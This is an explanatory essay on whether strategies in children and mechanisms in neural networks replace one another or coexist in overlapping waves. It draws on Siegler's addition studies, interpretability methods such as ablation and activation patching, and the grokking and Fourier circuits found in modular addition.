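# Competing and coexisting mechanisms in neural networks: does training proceed in overlapping waves?

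## Two pictures of change in a learner, and how to look inside a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the program does some task well. A trained network can have more than one way of doing the same task. For example, it may store the answers to sums it was trained on and also compute sums by a general rule. How a network comes to have both methods, and whether one replaces the other by the end of training, resembles an older question in developmental psychology. Researchers there have long disagreed about what happens to a child's old way of thinking when a new one arrives, and the two pictures of change in this section come from that disagreement.

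### Replacement and overlapping waves

In the replacement picture, a learner has one strategy for a task at a time and swaps it for the next. A strategy here is a way of solving the task that shows in the answers it gives across different inputs. The picture resembles the stage theory of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. As Noba's *Cognitive Development in Childhood* explains, Piaget's stages are periods in which children reason alike about many superficially different problems. The stages follow a fixed order, and thinking in one differs fundamentally from thinking in another. Deans for Impact (2016), an American education organisation that doubts the theory, compares the idea to a staircase and notes that it implies more advanced knowledge replaces earlier knowledge. The replacement picture is narrower than Piaget's theory, since it concerns one task and not all of a child's reasoning.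 If a researcher gives one learner the same kind of problem every week, the replacement picture predicts a long run of answers from one strategy, a short changeover, and then a long run from another. Stray answers from the old strategy count as slips. *Modelling children's Gear task strategy use with the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model* (de Bordes, Boom and colleagues, 2019) observes that developmental theory has commonly treated such variability as measurement error.

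The overlapping-waves picture treats the variability as part of learning. Several ways of solving a task are present together, and their relative use shifts gradually. The American psychologist Robert Siegler developed this picture largely from children's arithmetic. Fazio, DeWolf and Siegler (2016), in *Strategy Use and Strategy Choice in Fraction Magnitude Comparison*, give its main tenet as the claim that a person knows several ways of solving a problem at any time, and that the choice among them depends on both the problem and the learner. The same person may solve the same problem in two different ways in one session. If a researcher plots the share of problems that each strategy solves against experience, every curve rises and falls like a wave, and several are above zero at any moment. The weekly test should therefore show a mixture of strategies nearly every time, in gradually changing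 proportions. Relapses are expected too. De Bordes and colleagues describe children who vacillate, return to less efficient strategies or leap ahead.

Better performance alone does not favour either picture. Fazio and colleagues list four sources of improvement in Siegler's theory: learners discover better strategies, rely more on the good ones they have, choose strategies that better suit each problem, and carry out known strategies more skilfully. The last of these raises accuracy even if the mixture of strategies stays the same. The theory also allows an old strategy to disappear, because its wave can fall to zero.

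Sampling can also mislead researchers about whether change is gradual or sudden. According to *Stages in Theory and Experiment. Fuzzy-Structuralism and Piagetian Stages*, developmental curves in the Piagetian tradition often show the proportion of children in each age group who can do a task, and this proportion stands in for the development of an individual. If ten children each switch overnight, but at different ages, the group's curve climbs gradually. Conversely, a researcher who visits once a year can mistake a shift that took several months for a jump. Noba's answer to whether development is continuous is "It depends on how you look at it and how often you look." Networks are easier to study in this respect because a researcher can examine a single learner as often as the training run's saved copies allow.

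### What training changes

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights. For each input, the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The training loss measures how badly the network does on its training examples. It is usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30. Each training step uses a batch of examples to work out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes those changes. This is often repeated many thousands of times. Because the loss depends only on the output, two mechanisms (a mechanism is any internal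 process that produces an answer) have the same loss if they give the same probabilities on the training examples, however differently they reach them.

Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty that favours small weights. In its simplest form, each update also shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction, say one part in a thousand. A weight that has no effect on the loss then falls to about 37% of its size after 1,000 updates and keeps shrinking, while a weight that the correct answers depend on settles where the updates that reduce the loss balance the shrinkage. Weight decay is therefore one way an unused mechanism can disappear. The standard measure of total weight size is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared weights, so a network with two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. If two mechanisms do equally well on the training examples but one needs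 a larger norm, weight decay pushes training towards the one with the smaller norm.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one moment in training. Researchers can use checkpoints to give a new test to an earlier stage of a network, whereas a psychologist cannot give a ten-year-old a new test as she was at six. They can also run the same checkpoint on a million problems without the network learning from them. The study of how mechanisms form across checkpoints is called developmental interpretability. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) contrasts it with work that analyzes only the finished network.

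### How a transformer adds up an answer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, pieces of words or digits, and keeps a long list of numbers for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running record the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it. A typical layer has two parts. The first contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a weight for each token it can read from, takes a weighted sum of the information at those tokens, and writes the result at the current token. The second part is an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each token's numbers separately. It multiplies them by a grid of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero, and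 multiplies the result by another grid.

After the last layer, a final grid of weights turns the stream into logits. Because the stream is a sum of everything that the parts have written, each logit is a sum as well. In the decomposition that *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses, the logit of a possible answer *w* is

logit(*w*) = (term from the input itself) + (sum of terms from attention) + (sum of terms from the MLPs)

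where each term is the part's output multiplied by the column of final weights that belongs to *w*. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads within a layer also add independently, so the attention sum splits further, head by head. Two mechanisms can therefore both push on one answer, or push on rival answers, and the output reflects the total.

The sum needs two qualifications. Transformers rescale the stream at various points (layer normalisation), though for a given input this roughly multiplies every contribution by the same factor. More seriously, later parts take the output of earlier parts as input, so although the terms still add up, changing an early one can alter later ones.

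A circuit is a set of parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it more formally as a subgraph of the network's computation, with components or internal features as its nodes and the flow of information between them as its edges. A circuit is one way to describe a mechanism, but some mechanisms may be too spread out to describe clearly as circuits.

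### An invented example

Imagine a small transformer that reads two whole numbers and answers "left" or "right" according to which is larger. In most of its training pairs, the two numbers have the same number of digits, so comparing the leading digits usually gives the right answer. Suppose one circuit in the network compares only the leading digits and another compares the whole values. Given 47 and 31, both favour "left". Given 9 and 12, the leading-digit circuit favours "left", because 9 is more than 1, but the whole-value circuit favours "right".

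The table shows the pair 9 and 12 at four checkpoints, with all other contributions set to zero. The logit margin is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer.

| Training step | Leading-digit circuit adds to "left" | Whole-value circuit adds to "right" | Logit margin | Probability of "right" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 | 12% | left |
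| 2,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 38% | left |
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 62% | right |
| 4,000 | 3.0 | 5.0 | +2.0 | 88% | right |

Anyone who saw only the answers would report a replacement between steps 2,000 and 3,000. Inside the network, however, the leading-digit circuit has not changed, and the whole-value circuit has grown steadily from the start. This is gradual reweighting, a slow change in how much each existing mechanism contributes to the output. In a real network the contributions would vary from pair to pair, so accuracy over many pairs would rise over a stretch of training rather than at a single step, but it could still rise much more sharply than the circuits' contributions change. Barez and colleagues make the general point that changes in behaviour and changes inside a network need not happen together or be equally abrupt. The best-known case is grokking, a jump in accuracy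 on unseen examples long after a network has learned its training examples.

### Telling mechanisms apart

A diagnostic test set consists of inputs for which different strategies give different answers. In the example, the researcher needs pairs such as 9 and 12, because pairs such as 47 and 31 don't separate the strategies. She should also include 12 and 9, in case the network has merely drifted towards choosing the number on the right. Even then, an answer of 9 also fits a strategy she may not have thought of, choosing the shorter number. The pair 3 and 41 separates the two, because the leading-digit strategy gives 41 and the shorter-number strategy gives 3. A diagnostic test set can distinguish only the strategies its designer has thought of. Psychologists can also ask people how they solved each problem, and Fazio and colleagues argue that reports given immediately afterwards are a valid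 guide in several kinds of numerical task.

Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what depends on it. Removing the leading-digit circuit's contribution at step 2,000 changes the scores for 9 and 12 to 0 for "left" and 2.5 for "right", so the network answers correctly. The whole-value circuit was already present but outweighed. At step 4,000 the same ablation leaves the answer at "right" but raises the margin from 2 to 5, so the leading-digit circuit was still active. A researcher who recorded only answers might conclude that it had gone.

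Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour with everything outside it disabled. They say real circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. One reason is redundancy. On 47 and 31, the network still gets the right answer if the researcher removes either circuit alone, so each looks unnecessary when tested by itself. The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the part's output. Setting it to zero may give the rest of the network inputs unlike any it had in training, and any damage may come from that mismatch. Researchers therefore often substitute the part's average output, or its output on some other input.

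Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, and replacing a part's activations with those from another input can show what information the part carries. Kendiukhov describes the usual procedure, activation patching, in which a researcher runs the network on one input, records a part's output, and inserts it while the network processes another. At step 4,000 of the invented example, the researcher runs the network on 9 and 3, where the whole-value circuit adds 5 to "left", and inserts the circuit's output into the run on 9 and 12. The scores become 8 for "left" and 0 for "right", which moves the margin from +2 to −8. She changed only the whole-value circuit's output, so that change caused the whole difference.

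Researchers can also move weights between checkpoints, for example by putting the leading-digit circuit's weights from step 1,000 into the network at step 4,000 and checking whether it behaves as before. Transplants between separately trained networks are riskier. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the residual stream, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Two networks may therefore store the same information in different directions, and a part taken from one would write to directions that the other does not read. It is safer to compare runs that start from a single checkpoint. In what Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment, researchers continue training from the same checkpoint several times and vary one factor, such as the order of the data or, to test whether an old circuit lasts, the strength of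 weight decay.

### Four separate questions

Kendiukhov's summary of the developmental question about a circuit includes "what other circuits did it compete with and replace along the way?" This combines several claims that need not all be true, and each needs its own evidence.

Mixed answers on a diagnostic test set suggest that a network contains several mechanisms at a given checkpoint, but a single crude mechanism can also produce mixed answers. A network can also give uniform answers while containing a second mechanism, as it does at step 2,000 in the example. Ablation gives stronger evidence, particularly when removing one mechanism reveals systematic answers produced by another.

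Testing whether influence shifts gradually between mechanisms requires a series of checkpoints, and the result can depend on the measure. Accuracy has a threshold, so a steady change in the logits can look like a sudden jump. The logit margin has no threshold, but a smooth margin does not prove that two mechanisms coexisted, because a single mechanism that slowly improves would also produce a smooth margin.

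Late checkpoints are needed to test whether the older mechanism survives, and here too the network's answers may be misleading. A mechanism can contribute to the output scores without ever determining the answer. Its circuit may also remain in the weights while other parts of the network cancel its contribution, leaving no trace in the output, so that only an intervention inside the network would detect it. The overlapping-waves picture requires a period of coexistence, so the later disappearance of the older mechanism does not by itself refute it.

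Siegler's theory holds that people choose a mechanism according to the problem, and that their choices yield good combinations of speed and accuracy. The invented network instead uses both its circuits on every pair, and the larger contribution determines the answer. A different network might use the leading-digit circuit only when the numbers have equally many digits, and the whole-value circuit only when they do not. At step 4,000 the two networks would give the same answers to 47 and 31 and to 9 and 12, but they would respond differently to ablation. Removing the leading-digit circuit would raise the first network's margin on 9 and 12 from 2 to 5 and leave the second network's margin unchanged.

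## Children's addition, where the overlapping-waves picture began

Children learning to add have several ways to get an answer. The table shows the main ones for 3 + 9. The two numbers being added are called addends.

| Strategy | What a child does on 3 + 9 | Numbers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Counting from one | Counts 1 to 3, then 1 to 9, then the whole collection from 1 to 12 | 24 |
| Shortcut counting | Counts straight through from 1 to 12 | 12 |
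| Counting on from the first addend | Starts at 3 and counts 4 to 12 | 9 |
| Counting on from the larger addend | Starts at 9 and counts 10, 11, 12 | 3 |
| Decomposition | Works out 3 + 10 = 13 and takes away 1 | 0 |
| Retrieval | Remembers that the answer is 12 | 0 |
| Guessing | Says a number | 0 |

Psychologists call counting on from the larger addend the "min strategy" because the number of counts equals the smaller (minimum) addend. *Variability in Single Digit Addition Problem-Solving Speed Over Time* (Reeve, Gray and colleagues, 2018) gives the rough order in which children take up the strategies: guessing, counting everything, counting on, and later decomposing sums and retrieving answers.

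Apart from guessing, every strategy in the table gives 12 if the child makes no mistake, so a diagnostic test set would not distinguish them. Researchers instead watch and listen to the child count, time the answer, look at the errors and ask the child what they did.

Siegler (2003) reports in *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education* that the same first-grader, given the same problem, will sometimes count from one, sometimes count on from the larger addend (the min strategy) and sometimes retrieve the answer. The staircase view that once prevailed held that children count from one when they start school, switch to the min strategy during first grade, and retrieve answers by third or fourth grade. A child may even do one task in two ways on successive days, according to American Educator (2008), a magazine for teachers. Strategy also depends on the problem. Four-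 and five-year-olds usually retrieve the answer to 2 + 2 but count for 4 + 3, according to Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*.

### How an average hid five strategies

For about 15 years, psychologists widely accepted that first and second graders add by the min strategy, which means counting on from the larger addend. The evidence was that solution times increased linearly with the smaller addend, as expected if children count this way. This pattern held for groups and for individual children in Europe and North America.

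*Transitions in Strategy Choices* summarises the 1987 study in which Siegler tested this conclusion. He timed young children on simple sums, as earlier researchers had, but also asked them how they had solved each one. When he averaged the times over all trials, he got the familiar straight line. But the children reported five approaches between them, and most children reported at least three. They said they had used the min strategy on only 36% of trials.

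Siegler then grouped the solution times by the strategy the child reported on each trial. When children reported the min strategy, the smaller addend accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in the pooled data. For every other reported strategy, it accounted for less than 40%. This result supports the children's reports as well as the conclusion about strategies, since the times would not have separated so cleanly if the children had been making up their explanations.

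A little arithmetic shows how the average can mislead. Imagine a child who uses the min strategy on 36% of trials, taking 2 seconds plus 1 second per count, and who otherwise takes 3 seconds whatever the smaller addend is. If *m* is the smaller addend, the average time in seconds is

0.36 × (2 + *m*) + 0.64 × 3 = 2.64 + 0.36*m*

which is still a straight line in *m*. A researcher who assumed that the child always counted on would conclude that each count takes about a third of a second, when it really takes a full second. The fit would look excellent and the description of the child would be wrong on nearly two trials in three. Averages over many examples can mislead researchers about a network's training in a similar way.

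### Discovering the min strategy

Siegler and Eric Jenkins, a graduate student, next tried to observe children as they learned a new strategy. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) describes the study, which was published in 1989. Siegler and Jenkins interviewed eight children every week for 11 weeks and gave them about 15 addition problems each time. After each problem they asked how the child had got the answer, and they classified the strategy from videotape. Studies like this, which follow individual learners closely while a change is under way, are called microgenetic.

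Seven of the eight children began to use the min strategy, although as far as the researchers could determine, their schools had taught them only to count from one. Failure of their old method did not prompt the discovery. All but one of the problems on which they first used the min strategy were ordinary, such as 2 + 5, 4 + 1 and 4 + 3; the exception was 1 + 24. Some children had earlier solved the same problem correctly in another way. They took longer than usual on the problem where they made the discovery and on the ones just before it, although these problems were not especially hard.

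How often children used the min strategy after discovering it depended heavily on the problems they were given. The researchers introduced sums such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to count from one but easy to count on from 24. In an account written while the study was still running, Siegler reported that within two sessions the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which children counted. The gain lasted after the children went back to more standard problems, so it was not just a response to the large numbers. Siegler thought then that the hard problems also helped children discover the strategy, but in the published study, as Jones and VanLehn report it, these problems increased use only among children who had already discovered it.

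Children kept using older strategies after a better one was available. Jones and VanLehn say that children always mix their strategies, sometimes from one trial to the next. According to Siegler, some children misreported their strategy, saying they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger addend, which is a reason to use videotape as well as the children's explanations.

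Children reach the min strategy in steps. All eight children invented shortcut counting, and some then began to start with the larger addend while still counting every number. In *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, Giles, Perfors and Mollica built a model to explain this order. It weighs strategies by how simple they are and by how quickly and accurately they give the answer. With these criteria alone, the model starts by counting on from one addend and moves straight to the min strategy, skipping the two slower methods that children use first. When the researchers add an early phase in which the learner tries to reproduce a teacher's slow method, the model follows the same order as children. On this account, shortcut counting comes next because it is faster than the taught method but still resembles it. The model explains the order of discovery better than it explains why one child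 goes on using several strategies.

### A model of how children choose

Siegler and Jeff Shrager published a computer simulation of strategy choice in 1984. *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) divides the theory behind the simulation into a representation of problems, a way of generating answers, and a way of learning from those answers.

The representation links each problem to several possible answers, including wrong ones, and each link has its own strength. To solve a problem, the simulation first sets a confidence threshold. It then tries to retrieve an answer, choosing each one with a probability equal to its strength divided by the total strength of all answers to the problem. If the chosen answer's strength exceeds the threshold, the simulation gives that answer. Otherwise it may try again, and if retrieval keeps failing it falls back on counting. Whatever answer it gives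 becomes more strongly linked to the problem. In the 1984 version, a correct answer gained twice as much strength as a wrong one.

A young child may associate 3 + 4 with 7, but also with 3 and 4, which are in the question, with 5, which comes next when counting "3, 4", and with nearby numbers reached by miscounting. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the strengths of these associations are 0.05 for 3, 0.10 for 4, 0.20 for 5, 0.15 for 6, 0.30 for 7, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 9, which sum to 1. Suppose also that the threshold stays at 0.40, the child makes one attempt at retrieval, and each correct answer adds 0.10 to the strength of 7.

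At the start, no answer exceeds 0.40. The child retrieves 7 on 30% of attempts but is not confident enough to say it, so she counts every time. After two correct answers, 7 has a strength of 0.50 out of a total of 1.20. She now retrieves and states it on 0.50 / 1.20 = 42% of trials. On the other 58%, she thinks of a weaker answer, rejects it and counts. The table continues the calculation, assuming she counts accurately.

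| Correct answers so far | Strength of 7 | Total strength | Trials solved by retrieval | Trials solved by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 65% | 35% |
| 60 | 6.30 | 7.00 | 90% | 10% |

The strength of 7 rises by the same amount each time, but retrieval jumps from 0% to 42% of trials once that strength passes the threshold. If the threshold varies from one problem to the next, the jump becomes a gradual rise. Either way, there is a long period in which the child sometimes counts and sometimes remembers the answer to the same sum, and the two occasions differ only in the outcome of a random draw.

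Mistakes also add strength: each time the child miscounts and says 6, that answer gains 0.05. After six such mistakes its strength is 0.45, and she will sometimes state 6 from memory. Siegler concludes that accurate counting is eventually replaced by retrieval, which is faster, because it concentrates strength on the right answer.

Siegler offers two kinds of evidence for this link. Children who count accurately also tend to retrieve accurately, though that may only be because some children are better at arithmetic. The errors are stronger evidence. Children who work out 8 × 4 by repeated addition often add one 4 too few or too many and get 28 or 36, or make a mistake in the adding and get 33. Children make the same kinds of error when they retrieve answers, and adults make them under time pressure. The simulation was wrong on eight of its first ten attempts at 8 × 9, but by the end of learning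 it gave 72 on 99% of trials, because its backup methods produced 72 more often than any other single answer.

The threshold also helps to explain differences between children with equal knowledge. Siegler describes a group of first-graders he calls perfectionists, who match the good students in accuracy, mathematics achievement and IQ scores. But they answer from memory only on the easiest problems and count to solve the rest. In the worked example, a child with a threshold of 1.20 would keep counting until she had given ten correct answers, while a classmate with the same memories but a threshold of 0.40 would begin to retrieve after two.

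In the 1984 model, a child always tries retrieval before counting. In a later version that Siegler describes, retrieval, counting from one and the min strategy each have a strength based on their past speed and accuracy, both in general and on the particular problem. The simulation chooses among them in proportion to these strengths. New strategies get temporary "novelty points" so that the simulation tries them before they have a record. The best strategy depends on the sum. For 9 + 1, the min strategy takes 1 count, while counting from one takes 10. For 5 + 5, the min strategy saves less, taking 5 counts instead of 10, and young children find it harder to count on from an arbitrary number than to start at one. So for a while the simulation mostly uses the min strategy for 9 + 1 and counts from one for 5 + 5, as kindergarteners and first-graders do.

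In both versions, the counting procedure falls out of use on familiar sums but remains available for harder ones. Evidence from older learners is mixed on how far this holds for people. Reeve and colleagues say that less efficient strategies eventually drop out of a child's repertoire, whereas Siegler says that even adults go on using slower, less accurate strategies alongside better ones. A child's set of strategies can also grow. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third and fifth graders as groups used the same nine strategies for sums such as 34 + 68, but that individual fifth graders used more of them than individual third graders did.

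Psychologists still disagree about whether adults count when they add single digits. Some hold that adults count so quickly and automatically that they mistake it for remembering. Chen and Campbell (2018) argue against this "compacted counting" theory, saying that the data offered for it clearly violate some of its predictions and that a well-known model of direct retrieval also predicts the critical results. Evidence from outside a learner can mislead, because a strategy can become too quick to see and the person using it may be unable to report it.

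### Fitting waves, and finding rules

Siegler drew his overlapping waves without equations behind the curves. Jan Boom and colleagues turned the drawing into a statistical model, the Dynamic Overlapping Waves Model. De Bordes and colleagues explain that it combines latent growth curves, which describe how each person changes over time, with item response theory, the branch of statistics used to design tests. A child's position on one hidden scale of skill determines how likely the child is to use each strategy. As the child moves up the scale, the probability of using an intermediate strategy rises and then falls.

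A common formula from item response theory illustrates how this works. Number the strategies from least to most advanced. For a child at position θ, the probability of using strategy *k* or a more advanced one is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ)))

where *b*ₖ is the point on the scale at which that probability reaches one half and *a* sets how steeply it rises. With three strategies, boundaries at 0 and 2, and *a* = 1, a child at position 1 uses the lowest strategy 27% of the time, the middle one 46% and the highest 27%. If *a* is 10, the same child uses the middle strategy on more than 99.9% of trials. The formula therefore covers both pictures, since a very steep curve is almost a staircase. A good fit is evidence for waves only if the estimated curves overlap substantially, and if individual children really do move back and forth between strategies.

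De Bordes and colleagues applied the model to 66 Dutch children, aged about 11, who had to predict which way the last gear in a chain would turn. Some traced the motion from gear to gear, some labelled each gear as turning left or right, and some used the rule that the first and last gears turn in opposite directions when the number of gears is even. The model ordered the strategies as expected, from tracing to abstract rules and from less to more efficient, while allowing for children who fell back to earlier strategies or skipped ahead. Each child solved 30 puzzles but explained their solutions only after every third one, so the study would miss some switching within a set of three. The model also assumes that the strategies can be ranked along one scale, which suits gears and arithmetic better than tasks with several equally good methods. Van der Ven and colleagues had used the same approach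 in 2012 to study children learning multiplication.

The strongest evidence for something more like replacement comes from a different task, the balance scale, where a child sees weights at various distances on either side of a pivot and says which side will go down. In 1976 Siegler described a series of rules that children seem to follow. The simplest is to choose the side with more weight. A more advanced rule also considers distance when the weights are equal, and the correct one multiplies weight by distance. With three weights at distance 2 on the left and two at distance 4 on the right, the simplest rule gives left, but the correct rule gives right because 2 × 4 is more than 3 × 2. Unlike addition strategies, these rules give different answers on problems like this one, so a diagnostic test set works well for identifying which rule a child is using.

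Jansen and van der Maas (2002) analysed children's answers on this task with latent class analysis. The method assumes that each child belongs to one of a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer to each problem, and estimates the groups from the answers. This can distinguish patterns of answers that have the same overall average. Suppose that children get half of ten conflict problems right on average. If half the children get nearly all of them right and the other half nearly none, there are two groups with different rules. If every child gets about five right, each may be mixing rules, or guessing.

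Jansen and van der Maas found groups of children whose answers matched distinct rules, with older children in the groups with more advanced rules. This is a real problem for the view that all cognitive change consists of smoothly shifting mixtures, but it does not establish the replacement picture. Some children used rules inconsistently, and Jansen and van der Maas presented their account of development as a restricted form of the overlapping-waves model, with both sudden and gradual transitions. Comparing children of different ages also cannot show how any one child moved from one rule to the next. Boom and ter Laak replied in 2007 after examining variability on the same task closely, and de Bordes and colleagues cite Boom and ter Laak's work and that of van der Ven's group in support of the overlapping-waves view of variability.

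Siegler and Jenkins suggested a distinction that may reconcile the two sets of results. As Jones and VanLehn quote them, some changes of strategy alter the answers, while others mainly alter how efficiently the learner reaches them, and failure may be the usual trigger only for the first kind. Counting from one works, so a child has little reason to stop, whereas a child who considers only weight will sometimes be wrong and can notice it. Replacement may therefore be more common where the old strategy fails.

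Evidence from another arithmetic task supports this only in part. *Learning in Waves* (Bower, 2001) describes psychologist Martha Alibali's studies of third and fourth graders solving problems such as 3 + 5 + 4 = __ + 4, on which many children add up all the numbers. Although their old strategies gave wrong answers, most children improved haltingly over repeated trials after instruction. Abrupt changes occurred mainly among children who started with only one or two strategies and then learned a specific procedure for solving the problems. Those children later did much worse on new problems involving multiplication. The number of strategies a learner starts with may therefore matter as much as whether the old ones fail.

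### A neural version

Rahman and Shrager's Small Math Model (2025) implements the 1984 theory in a small neural network that learns to count up and to add numbers from 1 to 5. It represents each number as a list of adjustable values and has a gate, similar in purpose to attention, that learns how much weight to give each addend. The model has two strategies for addition, direct recall and finger-counting. It chooses between them using the entropy of its answer probabilities, which measures how spread out they are. Higher entropy means lower confidence, and the model resorts to finger-counting when its confidence falls below a threshold.

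Finger-counting depends on the model's own ability to count, which it learns from the beginning of training. The answers it gets by counting become training examples for recall, so a model that counts poorly can learn wrong sums from its own counting errors, as children do in Siegler's account.

Rahman and Shrager trained the model for 50,000 steps and varied when addition began. In every case, accuracy on sums stayed flat for a while and then climbed quickly, while finger-counting rose to its peak. Accuracy then paused briefly and rose slowly to near perfection, while finger-counting went through several smaller peaks and declined gradually to zero. If addition began too early, poor counting interfered with it at first, but further training soon corrected this. On 3 + 4, the model's early answers clustered on 3, 4 and 5 and on near misses such as 6 and 8, as in the worked example above.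 By the end, it gave 7 a probability of almost 1.

The curve for finger-counting is a wave, but much of its shape comes from the model's design. Rahman and Shrager built in both strategies, the confidence threshold and the rule that low confidence leads to counting. Once recall improves enough to clear the threshold, the model stops counting, so the eventual decline is close to guaranteed. The timing of the rise and the interference from early addition are more informative, because they depend on what the network learned about counting. Rahman and Shrager claim that the results validate the core mechanisms of strategy choice theory. The results do show that those mechanisms work when part of the system is a neural network trained in the usual way, but they cannot show that a network with no built-in strategies would develop several of its own or shift gradually from one to another. Rahman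 and Shrager plan to add strategy discovery.

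## Modular addition: memorised answers and a general rule in one network

Modular addition is addition that wraps round after a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. A network can fit its training examples on this task by storing every answer or by computing the sum, but only computing the sum works on pairs of numbers it has never seen.

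### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables for addition, division and other operations, mostly modulo 97. They gave every number its own arbitrary symbol, so the network saw no digits and could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations. They trained the network on part of each table and tested it on the rest.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and approached perfection only near a million. They named this late jump from chance towards perfect accuracy on unseen examples "grokking".

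The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rise more or less together. For one table of permutations, when the network was trained on 25–30% of the entries, each percentage point of data removed lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%, so cutting the data from 30% to 25% made it five to eight times as long. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to training, although the million-step run used no weight decay.

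A grokking network's answers fit the replacement picture. To find out what happens during the long delay before the network generalises, researchers first had to work out what the trained network computes.

### The rule inside the network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to compute a + b modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each epoch was a single update on the whole training set. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy approached 100% only after about 10,000 epochs.

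The rule they found in the weights turns numbers into angles. Pick a whole number *k* from 1 to 112, called the frequency, and let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*. Adding 113 to *a* turns the angle through *k* full circles and leaves it pointing the same way, so the wrapping-round takes care of itself. The network stores the cosine and sine of each number's angle in its embedding, the list of values with which each input token starts. Attention and the MLP then combine the two inputs by multiplication, following two standard identities:

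cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The final weights compare the result with every possible answer *c* using a third identity:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For a given *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so the network can keep them in its final weights and only has to multiply and add. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because 113 is prime, this happens only when *c* equals *a* + *b* modulo 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

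A modulus of 7 is small enough to work by hand. For example, 5 + 4 is 9, or 2 modulo 7. With *k* = 1, each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 is at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the second gives a sine of 0.87 + 0.10 = 0.97. These are the values for 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table shows the score of each candidate answer for all three distinct frequencies.

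| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Each frequency alone gives 2 the highest logit, but by a margin of only 0.38. The highest-scoring wrong answer differs between frequencies, so adding the rows raises the margin to 3.5. This gain matters more for larger moduli. Modulo 113, a single frequency always has a wrong answer one 113th of a turn away from the right one, which leaves a margin of about 0.0015 before the network scales up the logits.

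Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits were slightly harmful.

### Three periods of training

Once they knew the rule, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They arranged the network's scores in a table with one cell for each pair of inputs and used a Fourier transform to split the table into waves of different frequencies. The rule uses only a few of these waves. Memorised answers have no regular pattern, so they should be spread thinly over all the waves.

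Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves of the five key frequencies (and a constant) remain. It is low if the network can answer the questions using the rule alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can still answer those examples without the rule. The two measures divide training into three periods.

| Period | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
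|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat and low | Flat and high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

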